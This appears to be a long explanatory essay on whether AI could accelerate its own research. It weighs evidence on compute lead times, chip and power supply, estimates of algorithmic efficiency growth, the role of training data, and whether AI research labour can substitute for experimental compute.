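Bigger projects take longer because they exhaust the existing supply of chips, buildings and power. A company that needs a thousand chips can rent them from a cloud provider within days, but one that needs tens of thousands has to order them and wait tens of weeks. Hundreds of thousands often require a new building, and a million or more can also require a new power plant. Beyond that, there aren't enough chips, so factories have to be upgraded or built. Upgrading a factory requires machines that come largely from the Dutch company ASML and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. The factory then needs time to install them and get most of its chips to work. Building a new factory takes longer. Construction alone takes about three years at TSMC's site in Arizona, and permits could add more time.

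Overall, Edelman and Ho think each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They expect this to slow investment too. Nobody knows how much a cluster a thousand times larger would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see how well the resulting model sells, and then decide on the next one. The longer each step takes, the longer they wait for those sales results. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Edelman and Ho estimate about 2035 when they account for lengthening lead times. They acknowledge that the effect could be half as large.

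To train Grok 3, xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. A project of that size typically takes one to two years. The usual lead time is well above the physical minimum, so a company that badly wants to build faster may be able to. But even the quickest of the larger sites in Epoch's database take more than a year.

Schedules for the largest sites may also have shortened. In 2025, Edelman and Ho gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion cluster. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026. The two dates may refer to different stages, since companies open such sites one building at a time. Still, the largest sites don't show the predicted slowdown so far. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power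 at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the electrical power record.

Electricity may become a tighter limit. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's. China and the United States, which have larger grids, can meet the demand more easily. In the United States, companies favour states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation. Residents can also delay a site by fighting its permits.

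The makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear would need new factories too. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that, at usual margins, these factories are worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A better coding model doesn't shorten that payback period, though it might convince a manufacturer that the demand will last.

Memory is another limit, especially for inference. A chip running a large model often has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips, so faster arithmetic alone doesn't help much. Epoch's index of inference performance accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of AI researchers that laboratories could run may therefore have grown faster than the usual compute figures imply, which slightly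 supports the feedback loop view.

### How better AI could bring more hardware

AI could design better chips, help manufacture more of them, or earn the money to buy them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a case where AI does all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In that case, chips would improve without new factories, and AI trained on the better chips would then do more and better chip research.

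Each doubling of the resources for hardware research has historically come with about five doublings of performance per dollar, compared with the estimate of 1.2 that Forethought uses for AI software. Forethought gives the chip-design loop a roughly 65% chance of accelerating by itself once AI does all the work, against about 50% for software. These are rough guesses, and AI's thinking alone should yield fewer than five doublings, because the historical research budget also paid for equipment.

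Better chip designs take effect more slowly than better software. Forethought estimates that a laboratory can train a new model in about three months. A chipmaker needs months to bring a new technology into its factories and many more to produce a large stock of chips. Hardware gains also come in bursts. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using AI to cut six months off a chip's design today would probably add little to the compute available a year from now.

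Manufacturing has the longest delay. To automate it fully, robots would have to mine the materials, build the factories and run them. Forethought thinks this loop is the most likely of the three to accelerate (about 80%), because robots that can build more robots double their output when their number doubles. But it expects companies to automate this work last, and each round requires new factories, which take years. Edelman and Ho say robots and AI-optimised designs could speed up construction, but call this very speculative.

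The third route, through revenue, can begin before there are robots or AI systems that design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines a technological loop with an economic one. In the technological loop, automating research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, as when better software helps chip designers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. For an AI company, a better model brings in more sales, which pay for more chips, which help to produce the next model. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, even if neither loop could do so alone.

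In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% in other sectors leads to a singularity (infinite growth) within six years, only slightly longer than it takes to build a chip factory. If growth followed this path, most of the extra compute would have to come from existing factories, better chips and better software. Ord's argument that each turn of a loop takes a minimum time also applies here.

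Anthropic's fourfold gain in revenue per unit of compute shows how the economic loop could work, because each chip now earns much more towards the next one. Across the industry, however, investment has grown faster than income. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Investment in computing infrastructure had reached 1.4% of US GDP, double its earlier share.

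Companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. The pace of construction then depends on both what AI earns now and what investors expect it to earn. An impressive model can lead investors to fund data centres before it has earned much, and disappointing sales could lead them to stop.

Over the next year or so, extra money may not buy many extra chips. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI looked at Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If chips, power or buildings are scarce, a richer laboratory mostly outbids other buyers. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the former xAI, as the owner of the original Colossus data centre and Anthropic as its user. Anthropic got this capacity without waiting for construction, but the industry gained no compute.

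In the longer run, revenue could decide whether the feedback loop sustains itself. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, that required each extra ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%, and AI assistance supplied about 9%. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and the best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so compute grew by roughly 7% per point. If better models caused nearly all of that growth, and research staff grew at the same rate, the total effect would be about 15%, which is the threshold. If better models caused only a third of it, the total would be about 11%.

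Nobody has measured that fraction. The calculation also leaves out the delays and uses the fourfold uplift, which is probably inflated. But it also omits the direct gain from using the extra chips for larger training runs.

Over one year, advances in AI can barely change the industry's total compute, because nearly all the chips and buildings that will be in use already exist or are on order. A single company has more freedom because it can rent capacity from others or move its own chips into training. Five years is long enough to build two rounds of gigawatt data centres or one new chip factory, and the money today's models attract can influence all of this construction. Over that period, it's hard to treat the growth of compute as independent of how capable AI becomes.

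However, this gives little support to the claim that AI speeds up AI research. Customers pay for a useful model whether people or AI wrote its code. Even if AI contributed nothing to research, revenue from customers such as accountants could bring the next data centre forward. A feedback loop that runs through customer revenue is therefore compatible with the exogenous scale view.

### If compute growth slows

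In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how slower growth in compute would affect capability. They use a version of Jones's equation with experimental compute in place of research labour. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. They also assume that experimental and training compute grow together, so a slowdown reduces the growth of both parts of effective compute, the chips and the algorithms, in the same proportion. They find that if compute growth halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

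They apply this to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. The forecast has compute growing at roughly its historical rate until about 2028, then slowing. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

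In their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that research labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out self-sustaining acceleration through software, so the forecast isn't evidence against that feedback loop. It describes what a slowdown would do if the loop never started.

It also requires each doubling of effective compute to multiply the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a fairly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive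 because it covers only two families.

METR's researchers were more optimistic in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and more investment in algorithms to offset part of that slowdown. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

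Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if human labour also contributes to progress. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year and labour partly able to replace experiments, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. The check leaves out AI labour, but the same formula can include it. If compute had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to cancel out the slowdown. A fourfold uplift from AI, on top of staff growth, would be enough if it were repeated every year. A single fourfold uplift would make up for a little over a year of slower compute growth.

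## How much past progress came from training compute

A slowdown in compute growth would matter more if compute has driven most of AI's progress. Researchers estimate its contribution with growth accounting, which economists use to divide economic growth among extra workers, extra machinery and everything else. AI researchers measure how fast capability and training compute have risen, then estimate how much of the rise in capability the extra compute would have produced alone. They attribute the rest to algorithmic efficiency.

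The following arithmetic is illustrative and doesn't come from the studies below. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 15, or about 59%, of that growth. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, compute accounts for about 41%. Most published estimates of efficiency growth fall in or near the range between threefold and tenfold a year, so the disagreement is largely about whether compute contributed somewhat more or somewhat less than half.

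The remainder is hard to interpret because it includes anything that raises a model's scores without adding to the recorded compute. Better training text does this, and so does post-training (the reinforcement learning and other work that follows pretraining) if researchers know only the pretraining compute. Distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also do this. DistilBERT, an early case that Anson Ho cites in a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Companies can also prepare a model for the benchmarks, which raises its score more than its usefulness.

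Companies rarely publish their training compute, so errors in outsiders' estimates also end up in the remainder. Even good estimates can imply absurd growth rates over short periods. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out that if this were a trend, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, a year.

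### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The estimate of 3x comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, the amount of text it learned from, and its error in predicting standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation in which the error L falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D increase:

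L = A / N^α + B / D^β

The other letters are constants. The study accounted for better methods by letting each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did. The study covers only pretraining, and it ends before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

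It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Laboratories with more compute may also have had better methods, in which case the equation can't reliably separate the effects of the two. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, which Ho accepts is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

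*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead of prediction error. Its method, which also produces the ECI, gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Fitting these numbers to 1,324 results from 179 models puts old and new models on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

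They then wrote capability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, whose members differ in size but share the same data and training methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b had risen by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability had fallen by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

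That figure depends on just twelve Llama models. The estimate is 4x a year from the Llama 2 family and 20x from Llama 3.1, and nobody has explained why the Llama 3.1 models gain so much less from extra compute. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

Ho's best guess is now about 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He admits that this guess might change from day to day. It is a judgement drawn from several studies, so it shouldn't count as a separate measurement.

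The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It finds that the least training compute used to reach a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This measures how quickly other developers can catch up with an existing capability, which is easier than leading, partly because a follower can distil the leader's model. Later models may also have had more preparation for the benchmarks, and many of them use more compute on each answer. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how fast the leading laboratories' own methods improve.

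| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute's share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3x | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6x | 47% |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | A judgement covering all training | 10x | 41% |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16x–60x | 28–37% |

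The shares in the last column aren't in the sources. They assume that training compute grows fivefold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 3x figure alongside Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x and an estimate of 3x based on prices. The price-based estimate is about the cost of running a model, not training one, so its agreement with the other two doesn't confirm them.

### How much capability a unit of compute buys

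Using the slope of 6.5 from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a fivefold increase in compute each year adds about 10.5 ECI points a year. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since its growth sped up in 2024, so compute alone would explain about 70% of the rise. Efficiency would only need to double each year to explain the remaining 4.5 points.

That is slower than every estimate in the table. If efficiency tripled each year, the ECI should rise by nearly 18 points, and if it grew tenfold, by about 25. At least one of these numbers must be wrong.

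The slope is a likely cause. A line drawn through models from several different years is too steep because newer models usually have better methods as well as more compute, and the line attributes the whole improvement to compute. Comparisons within Llama families avoid this problem because models in the same family use the same methods. With the slope that Ho and colleagues found in those comparisons, increasing compute fivefold each year adds 0.27 units of capability a year on their scale, about half of the 0.55 units by which the best models improved.

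On the ECI scale, that slope would be about 4.6 instead of 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, each ECI point would then have to increase research effort by about 22%, up from 15%. But a shallower slope also means efficiency has grown faster than the calibration assumes. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 13%, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

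Training compute may also have grown less than fivefold a year recently. If it only tripled each year, even the slope of 6.5 would allow for efficiency growth of about 3.4-fold a year. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute, but too few figures are public to show how much of the gap slower compute growth explains.

### Gains that grow with scale

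Growth accounting divides up past progress, but it doesn't show what would have happened with less compute. Some of the efficiency gains may have depended on larger training runs. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind that gain.

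The researchers began with ablations, in which they changed or removed one component of a model, retrained it, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. They tested improvements to the optimiser, the way a model represents word order, and several other components. Most of these cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to a 21.7x improvement in compute efficiency over a pre-2017-style model, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9x as efficient. Even with generous outside estimates for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100x.

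Those experiments used small models. Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. They compared the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward.

On logarithmic axes, the error of both the LSTM and the Transformer fell in a roughly straight line as compute increased, once the error that no model can remove was subtracted. The Transformer's line was steeper, so its advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the lines to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. An early Transformer and a modern one had nearly parallel lines, which means the better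 design saved nearly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. The difference between the two approaches is small for small models and increases for large ones.

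Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360x at the scale of 2023's training runs. The switch to Transformers contributes 352x, the Chinchilla rule 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. The first two depend on scale and together account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries may have come mostly from one invention, the Transformer, which became more valuable as laboratories built larger models.

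The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever-larger Transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The company invents nothing new, yet its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, its advantage stays at 2x, so the growth rate is zero.

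The evidence behind the 88% is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho calls the jump from such small runs to frontier scale, about five orders of magnitude, heroic. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they tune Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference in slopes were 25% larger or smaller. But their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

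They may also have underestimated how much depends on scale. They treat mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain increases with compute. One puts it at 7x for a 10^22 FLOP run, and the other at 20x for a 10^20 FLOP run. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to work better at scale, because a model has to succeed at some of its tasks before training can reinforce its successes, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence for this.

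### What would happen if compute stopped growing

In the extreme case, every algorithmic improvement would have no benefit until training runs got larger. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would stop improving and capability would stall, no matter how many human or AI researchers a laboratory had. The exogenous scale view would then be right about research as well as chips.

Extrapolating from the past is difficult because researchers chose what to work on while compute was growing. Researchers who expect next year's training run to be five times larger have good reason to look for methods that improve with size and to abandon those that help only small models. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would probably look for methods that get more out of those chips. We can't tell from past discoveries how many such methods exist, because few people had a strong reason to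 search for them.

Other fields suggest that there could be many. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) on programs that solve logical puzzles known as SAT problems. They ran modern programs on computers from 1999 and programs from the early 2000s on modern computers. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

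Language models have also improved at a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates that this corresponds to efficiency growing two- to fivefold a year. This rules out the extreme case in which models improve only when training compute grows, although OpenAI may have developed some of the methods in experiments that needed much more compute than GPT-3.

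Forethought estimates that if every training run since 2017 had used 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months with the actual growth in compute. The estimate uses an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues. Most of the growth at fixed compute came from switching to the Transformer. A laboratory can make that switch only once, so progress at fixed compute today could be even slower.

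Self-sustaining acceleration would have to happen at fixed compute. If progress at fixed compute is about half as fast as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration, the return to research also halves. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration then rises to about 30% per ECI point, far above the 9% they estimate AI contributes.

Forethought warns that the future could differ from the past in either direction. Larger training runs may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed at smaller scales, so a laboratory whose compute stopped growing at a very high level might have many new methods left to find. Larger runs also make good methods easier to recognise; for example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

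Ho thinks large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would already have found them. This argument is weaker if few people were looking. He concludes that a software-driven explosion is less likely than he used to think, though he doesn't think limits on compute rule it out.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Training compute alone does not seem to determine capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly better than GPT-4.5, released that February, though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 2.65 in its highest setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap about as large as the improvement in the best models over a typical year.

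At the average slope from the Llama families, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to get the same improvement from scale alone. The slopes of the individual families put the figure between 16 and about 100 times. Since GPT-5 used less compute, better methods must have contributed more than the equivalent of that increase in compute, at least as the benchmarks measure it.

The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all of OpenAI's gains came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. On a logarithmic scale, that would be about two thirds of a 28-fold gain.

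Proponents of the exogenous scale view can still point to three other uses of compute. GPT-5 used more compute for reinforcement learning, even though its total was smaller. It also uses more inference compute per answer in its highest setting. And larger models may have helped train smaller ones. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case GPT-4.5's compute contributed to a later model without being counted in that model's total.

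The comparison still shows that training compute alone does not decide capability. Compute continued to matter, though, because OpenAI could put more of its existing compute into reinforcement learning only until that stage took up a large part of the total. SemiAnalysis reports that the company has since fixed its problems with pretraining and can scale it up again.

GPT-5 isn't good evidence that AI had begun to speed up research either. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so its human researchers probably deserve most of the credit for the method.

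### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that training data explains much of the progress that scale and reasoning do not. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup but performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions generated by other models.

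Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on that. He also points to laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which provide training examples written or checked by people, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. Laboratories were paying doctors and other experts to write questions and explain their reasoning, and paying for replicas of popular websites for models to practise on.

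Millidge acknowledges that he is arguing largely from experience. The comparison with Qwen3 also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's training set was larger as well as better. He proposed testing his claim directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, newer data cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

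Patel and Han regard the gains from newer recipes and newer data as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But if the compute savings were fully independent, the newest recipe and the newest data together should cut the compute needed by a factor of 44. Patel and Han report a combined rate of 1.57x per year, which comes to only about 15x over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined improvements.

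The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little spare capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from nearly everything. Also, many improvements to model design keep very large training runs from failing or becoming impossibly slow, but don't save compute at small scale.

Patel and Han's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Training on text that resembles exam questions can raise a model's benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Better data could therefore explain some of the difference between the 3x estimate, which uses prediction error, and the higher estimates from benchmarks.

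If data is the main source of progress, AI may be well suited to speeding it up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, notes that automated researchers could find many data improvements by trying different data and checking how the resulting models perform. Ho adds that the limits on progress at fixed compute may be weaker for data than for model design, and that explosive progress from better practice environments is at least conceivable.

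The supply of useful data could run short, though. The datasets that Patel and Han tested are mostly selections from the same scrape of the web, and the gains from filtering it are limited. Synthetic data could add more, but they didn't test it, and producing it also takes compute. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that laboratories use around 20% of their compute to generate data, on top of the billions of dollars a year they spend on outside data.

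People who work on training data doubt that AI can take over as much of this work as optimists expect. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate many problems and keep only those whose answers a program can check. But Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that human expertise is still a severe bottleneck. His environments for defending models against malicious instructions require specialists in such attacks, and the supply of those specialists is limited.

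## Whether research labour can replace experimental compute

Specialists and the chips they use to test their ideas are both scarce. Even if AI did all the thinking in a laboratory, the compute available for experiments could still limit how fast research goes. Better planning gets more out of each experiment, but sceptics of the feedback loop expect this to help only up to a point, after which progress would slow because later ideas take more experiments to find.

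### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs take up a small part of what a laboratory spends on research and development (R&D). OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only 9.6% of it to the runs that produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Experiments were probably a large part of that 90%, but not all of it.

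The $5 billion total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, according to press reports. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which raises research to $2 billion, and added the two figures because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Even with the high estimate, GPT-4.5 would account for less than a quarter of the total.

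Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%.

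These figures measure money, and experiments get fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs and restart failed jobs. The figures also cover only three companies and no year after 2025. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI, but hasn't published how it will divide the money. Cunningham and colleagues count the split of R&D spending between staff, data, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

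Final training runs take about a tenth of the R&D budget, so a company has plenty of other compute that it could move into training. But companies presumably wouldn't spend the other nine-tenths on other work if they could easily do without it. The split doesn't show whether more researchers could replace some of the experiments. A company might buy a lot of experiments because nothing can replace them, or because chips are cheap compared with top researchers.

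### A formula for substitution

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three are scaled to equal 1 for today's laboratory. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the examples below use one half. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. It is 1 for perfect substitutes and negative for complements. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes by one per cent.

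Suppose AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour and the chips stay the same. If ρ is 0.5, labour and compute are substitutes, and research effort rises to 4.3 times its original level. The labour term becomes 10^0.5, or 3.16, its average with the compute term of 1 is 2.08, and squaring that gives 4.3. If ρ is −4, the two inputs are strong complements, and research effort rises by only 19%, because the labour term shrinks to almost nothing and the compute term contributes 0.5, which gives 0.5^(−1/4), or 1.19.

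The table gives the multiple of today's research effort for these and other values.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

As ρ approaches 0, the formula simplifies to the Cobb–Douglas form, in which each doubling of labour multiplies research effort by the same factor. Forecasters often choose this middle case, as in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

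ρ is hard to estimate from small increases in labour. A fourfold increase, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, gives 2.25 times the research effort at ρ = 0.5 and 1.6 times at ρ = −1, and a laboratory would have difficulty telling those apart. A thousandfold increase gives 266 times the research effort at ρ = 0.5 but only 2 times at ρ = −1.

### Opposite estimates from the same companies

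Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, to see how the mix of researchers and compute changed with prices. If wages rise while compute gets cheaper, a company that can easily use chips in place of researchers will buy many more chips per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. The size of that response equals σ if each company picks the cheapest mix for the research it wants.

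In the first version of the model, the inputs are researchers and research compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, calculated as research compute divided by the compute the company uses for training. This gives a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is compatible with zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they get extra experiments.

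The same history can support both conclusions because the price of compute can be measured per FLOP or per experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size. Per FLOP, compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, as they would if compute could replace labour. But frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. In a hypothetical case where a FLOP costs a tenth as much as before and a frontier model needs a hundred times as many FLOP, an experiment at one per cent of frontier size costs ten times as much. Experiments therefore became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their research money on them, which suggests they had no good replacement.

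The choice between the two versions matters a great deal for a laboratory with AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, the same condition as in Jones's equation with AI labour. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts, so with equal weights the return to research, λ/β, would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and progress can accelerate only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

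The researchers are rightly cautious about both estimates because their data are rough, especially for research compute. They had a single ratio, from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this practically assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which probably explains much of its suspiciously good fit (98% of the variation). Once training compute cancels out, the second estimate depends only on how headcount changed with prices.

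In one argument for the second version, Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the equation greatly changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so the estimate would probably have changed either way.

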